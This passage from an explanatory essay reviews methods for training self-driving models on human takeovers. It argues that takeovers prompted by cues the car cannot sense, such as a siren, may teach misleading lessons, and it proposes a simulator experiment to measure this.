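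Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to intervene when the system is about to do something bad. To test how much this matters, they simulated two kinds of supervisor. One usually intervened when it estimated that the system's action would lead to a clearly worse outcome than its own, and the other intervened at random. With random interventions, the average score fell from 77.8 to 35.1 for a robotic hand turning a pen, from 103.8 to 67.1 for a walking robot, and from 108.5 to 90.9 for a hopping one. Training was still of some use, since the walking and hopping scores remained well above those for HG-DAgger.

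This is evidence that uninformative interventions do harm, but it exaggerates the likely effect on a test fleet. Every intervention in the random condition was uninformative, whereas hidden cues may account for only a small share of a fleet's takeovers. A takeover for a siren also has a cause, and it appears random only because the system has no record of the sound.

### Preferring the driver's action to the car's

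Preference learning compares two actions in the same situation and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. A takeover seems to provide such a pair, with the driver's action as the better one and the car's intended action as the worse one.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, used simulated takeovers because they lacked public data from real ones. The program PDM-Lite, which Nguyen and colleagues later modified to ignore what a learner's cameras couldn't see, acted as the safety driver. In *TakeAD*, it still had full knowledge of the simulated world. It took over for two seconds when it predicted a collision or when its steering differed from the driving model's by more than a set amount.

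The model first copies the program's actions, mixed with its original training data. It then trains on preferences, using only the takeovers from the current round. Leaving out a constant, the loss that training tries to reduce is:

loss = −log σ(*β* log π(expert's action) − *β* log π(model's action) − *γ*)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to an action, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. *β* and *γ* are settings, both 0.1, and this *γ* is not the discount factor in RLIF. The "model's action" is the one to which the model currently gives the highest probability. Liu and colleagues set the constant so that the loss reaches zero once the expert's action becomes the most likely one.

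If a driver in a real car heard a siren and took over to brake, the training pair would rank braking above driving on, and the input would show an empty crossing. Simple copying would reproduce the driver's braking rate of 2.88%, but the preference loss keeps raising the probability of braking until it is the most likely action at crossings that look like this. That stage includes no examples of approaches where driving on was right, although the ordinary driving in the next round of copying would lower the probability of braking.

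In simulation, on a benchmark of 220 routes, four rounds of training with the method raised the driving score from 61.82 to 71.39 and the share of routes completed on time without a violation from 25.35% to 40.83%. In the first round, using both stages worked better than using either alone. Copying alone raised the driving score to 63.64 and preferences alone to 63.44, while both together raised it to 65.85.

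Liu and colleagues report one measure relevant to needless braking, "efficiency", which compares the car's speed with that of the traffic around it. It barely changed after training, from 194.93 to 193.30. The trained car was not noticeably slower overall, which counts against the idea that training on takeovers makes a car too cautious everywhere. However, needless braking at a few junctions would hardly change an average over 220 routes.

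PDM-Lite can respond to one kind of hidden cue, a vehicle that the model's cameras can't see. The average driving score nevertheless rose from 68.17 to 76.67 on a separate benchmark designed around blocked views. Liu and colleagues report only the driving score for that test, and this score doesn't separate needless braking from other faults. PDM-Lite's takeovers are also never triggered by a siren, knowledge of a school's closing time or a colleague's warning about a roundabout.

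Other researchers have trained models on preferences drawn from takeovers by real people. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) pairs the path that a sidewalk robot planned with the one its human operator drove instead. *ChairNav* (2026) uses 1,117 takeovers by wheelchair users, which lasted about a second and a half on average. It describes such takeovers as scarce, noisy and late, and suggests that dissatisfaction may build up for some time before a user acts. Its training also limits how far the preferences can move the model from its earlier version. This kind of limit would reduce the effect of wrong inferences from takeovers prompted by a siren, but also of correct inferences from takeovers prompted by a pedestrian.

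### Describing the moments before a takeover

Some driving models produce a short text giving an action and a reason before they produce a path. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this text to train such a model on the second before each takeover. The expert hasn't acted yet, so there is no driving action to copy, but the text can include a warning. The model learns to produce the warning, and because its path depends on its text, it should also start to slow down earlier.

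No human writes the warnings. PDM-Lite again acts as the driver, and its internal logic supplies a first description of what the car should do. Software then rewrites the description according to which of three conditions set off the takeover:

- **Follow:** the expert slows behind another vehicle and the model fails to respond for half a second.
- **Collision:** at current speeds, the car will hit something within one second.
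- **Restart:** the car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lanes.

For a collision, a mild instruction to slow down behind another vehicle becomes "Stop now to avoid a collision". The 20 frames before the takeover get the same kind of wording.

These warnings could refer to something the model can't detect, if the simulator tracks it. If PDM-Lite brakes for a van behind a wall, its logic may well refer to the van. The procedure can't produce warnings about a siren, a glance or a memory of the street, because PDM-Lite has no such input and none of the three conditions covers them. A developer who applied the same labels to real logs would have to omit the fire-station takeover or give it a wrong reason.

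A driver's spoken note could correctly say that there was a siren, but the images would still show an empty crossing. A model trained on enough such examples might learn to announce a siren at any junction with tall red doors, whether or not one was sounding. The note would help an engineer understand the takeover, but the car would still have no way to detect the next siren.

Gao and colleagues follow this with two-second simulations built from the takeovers. The model generates different texts, and each resulting path loses points for collisions and for straying from the expert's path. A simulation of the siren takeover would contain nothing to hit, so only the distance from the expert's path would count, and the model would score highest by braking as the driver did.

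Across three rounds, the driving score on the 220 routes rose from 84.79 to 89.72, and the average time to collision rose by 11.76%. In the first round, training on the takeovers themselves raised the time to collision from 7.23 to 7.56 seconds. Rewording the text barely changed that figure, but also training on the second before each takeover raised it to 7.99 seconds. Unnecessary braking can also increase the time to collision, but it doesn't seem to have happened on a large scale, because efficiency barely changed (248.79 before and 249.01 after). When the researchers switched off a rule that nudged a stationary car forward, the trained model also ran out of time on fewer routes than the original (9.22% compared with 12.39%).

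The time to collision stopped improving after the first round. Gao and colleagues, citing Nguyen and colleagues, think the likely reason is that the expert knows much more than the model's single front camera can show, but they didn't test this. If they are right, hidden information limited what the model could learn from takeovers, but that isn't evidence that hidden information made the car drive worse.

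### Training on 11,162 real takeovers

The methods so far relied on simulated drivers or robots. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used takeovers by drivers and safety testers in production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording runs from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after. After removing recordings with missing sensor data or broken paths, they had 11,162 takeovers and about four million frames.

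Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the problems in the raw logs, lane changes for 33.5% and avoiding obstacles for 22.3%. The rest involved braking, traffic signals and other matters. A takeover for a siren would fit best in this last group.

The driving model uses seven cameras and lidar to propose 32 possible paths for the next six seconds. It has no sound input, which is normal. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) describes sirens from hidden vehicles and shouted warnings as largely absent from car perception systems trained on data.

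Ren and colleagues start from the view that drivers sometimes take over too late and sometimes without needing to. Their method therefore doesn't copy every correction:

1. For each frame, software assembles 134 candidate paths. These are the model's 32 proposals, three randomly altered copies of each, the path the car actually took, and five versions of that path with the driver's correction moved earlier by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5 seconds.
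2. A second network, the scorer, learns to rank the candidates. For normal driving and for human driving after a takeover, it learns to favour the candidate closest to the recorded path. Frames within six seconds before a takeover count as negative, and training pushes the score of the recorded path down relative to the alternatives.
3. In those six seconds, the best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target if its score is higher by more than 0.1. This happened for about 34% of the frames that the researchers sampled.
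4. The driving model trains on the new targets. Only the parts that propose and select paths change, while its perception stays as it was.

If the driver brakes for the siren, the path recorded from the frame four seconds earlier consists of four seconds at normal speed and two of braking. The scorer learns to give this path a lower score, and the alternatives include both braking sooner and driving straight through. If other recordings show cars crossing similar junctions without trouble, the scorer may rank driving through highest, and the car learns nothing from the siren. It may rank braking sooner highest if many of the similar recordings are takeovers.

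Either way, the scorer's choice can't depend on the siren, because its only information about the scene is features from the cameras and lidar. But it can at least reject the driver's correction, which the preference loss in TakeAD can't. It can also keep a takeover in which nothing moved unusually, whereas DRARL's filter would discard it.

The researchers tested each version of the model by having it drive through scenes rebuilt from takeovers that they had kept out of training. Each percentage is the share of the 587 valid scenes that the car passed.

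| Scene | Original model | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Unprotected left turn | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All scenes | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Direct imitation, which trains on the recorded paths unchanged, passed 26 more scenes than the original model, and the full method passed 63 more. Direct imitation did slightly worse than the original when another vehicle cut in and when the car had to pass an obstacle. Based on the percentages, it passed only about five fewer scenes in the first group and one fewer in the second. Differences this small could easily be chance.

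### Braking before the siren starts

Moving a correction earlier makes sense if the driver reacted late to something the car could already detect. For example, a driver who swerves around a street cleaner at the last moment should have started swerving sooner, and the cleaner was in view all along. Such cases seem to be common. In the ADAS-TO dataset, Wang and colleagues found a visible cue five seconds beforehand in more than half of the dangerous-looking takeovers they examined.

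A siren may become audible only a moment before the driver brakes. If the gap is 1.5 seconds, moving the braking two seconds earlier puts it half a second before the sound. Moving it 2.5 seconds earlier puts it one second before the sound, and at 50 km/h the car would start to slow about 35 metres sooner than it did. A driver could have done this only by luck. The software checks that a shifted path starts at roughly the car's current speed and heading, but it has no information about when the cue arrived.

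Ren and colleagues found that the longest shifts helped the most. The car passed 75.25% of 594 scenes with only the half-second shift, 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and 81.48% with all five shifts. The shifts that help most with visible hazards are therefore also the most likely to move braking ahead of a sudden sound.

Adding a microphone wouldn't solve this by itself. If the scorer chose the longest shift, the training target would show the car braking while the microphone still recorded ordinary street noise, and the model would learn to brake when no siren was audible. A developer who knew when the siren became audible could allow only shorter shifts, but that requires a recording of the sound or a very precise note from the driver.

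Takeovers that really are late don't always need special treatment either. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) compares a method designed for late takeovers with several others in simulation. At an intersection, the late-takeover method's completion rate was similar to HG-DAgger's.

### A test rebuilt from the same sensors

The test scenes come from the same kind of recording as the training data. Software turns the camera and lidar data into a moving three-dimensional scene and produces new images as the simulated car leaves the recorded path. The other road users repeat their recorded movements. A car passes if it produces valid paths and doesn't hit a road user, an obstacle or a kerb.

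If the fire engine never came into view, the rebuilt junction is empty, as it is in a counterfactual replay. A model that learned to brake at every junction with red doors will pass, and so will one that drives straight through. The result is the same whether training taught the car a false lesson, a useful one or nothing.

The test can also be misleading if the fire engine did come into view. A car that brakes on every approach avoids the collision and passes, even if it detected nothing before braking. The extra braking counts as an improvement here. Its drawbacks would show up only on approaches where nothing is coming, and the benchmark has none of these because every scene comes from a takeover.

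Ren and colleagues checked the scorer on 15,202 frames of normal driving without takeovers. The path it chose was 1.56 metres from the expert's on average over six seconds, compared with 1.75 metres for a scorer trained without the penalty on paths before takeovers. So the penalty didn't make the scorer worse at judging ordinary driving. They don't report the same check for the finished driving model. A company could do it easily by running the old and new models on recordings of uneventful trips and counting how often each one brakes where the human didn't.

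### What the improvement implies about causes

One could argue from these results that hidden cues are a minor issue. Training on takeovers fixed more than a third of the scenes that the original model failed, and it would probably have achieved little if the cameras and lidar had missed the causes of most takeovers. The researchers' categories also support this argument, since over 90% of the problems concerned navigation, lane changes or obstacles.

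I think this is largely right for the fleet that Ren and colleagues studied. The model improved on unseen scenes, which would be hard to explain unless many of the takeovers contained information it could use.

But the success rate doesn't show what share of takeovers had hidden causes. If 5% of the 11,162 takeovers did, about 560 recordings could teach the car something false while the others produced the whole improvement. The tests also favour visible causes, because all five groups of scenes involve other traffic or the layout of the road. Some of the gains didn't depend on what the driver did after taking over. The car still passed 73.42% of the scenes when the researchers let the scorer choose only among the model's own 32 proposals, which requires data on when people took over but doesn't require copying their corrections.

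The categories are also less informative than they look. If a driver steers around a parked van because a child might step out, the takeover would probably be counted as avoiding an obstacle, even though only the van is visible and not the driver's reason for giving it so much room.

### How much of the harm has been shown

In these experiments, takeovers did the clearest harm when they were uninformative or made up too much of the training data. Luo and colleagues used random interventions to show the harm from uninformative takeovers. Gao and colleagues varied how often the model trained on takeovers instead of its original data. The model drove best when takeovers supplied 20% of the examples, and its score fell steadily as the share rose to 100%. They attribute the decline to the model losing what it had learned before, so hidden cues need not have played any part.

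The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is the closest to the fire station case. Their learner drove better after its simulated expert became more cautious and stopped reacting to things outside the learner's view. The improvement on the long routes was much larger than the variation between training runs. But the expert drove the whole way, so there were no takeovers. Nguyen and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the same principles apply to human demonstrations or to driving on real roads.

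The errors described for the fire station, such as braking at junctions with red doors or before a siren starts, follow from how the methods work, but these experiments do not demonstrate them. Each driving study reports an overall improvement, but none hides a cue from the learner and then counts both needless braking and missed hazards.

Researchers could test this in a simulator without much new equipment. A program like PDM-Lite would take over whenever it received a signal that an emergency vehicle was approaching, while the learner would receive only images. The researchers would train one model on all the takeovers, one on all except those caused by the signal, and one with the signal as an extra input. They would then run each model through the same junctions with and without an emergency vehicle.

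If the first model braked more often than the second on quiet approaches, it would have learned to brake needlessly from the siren takeovers. If it also hit fewer emergency vehicles, some of that braking would have been worthwhile. The third model would show how much a microphone could help. For the test to be realistic, some of the emergency vehicles would have to turn away before reaching the junction, because those are the takeovers that nothing in the recording explains.
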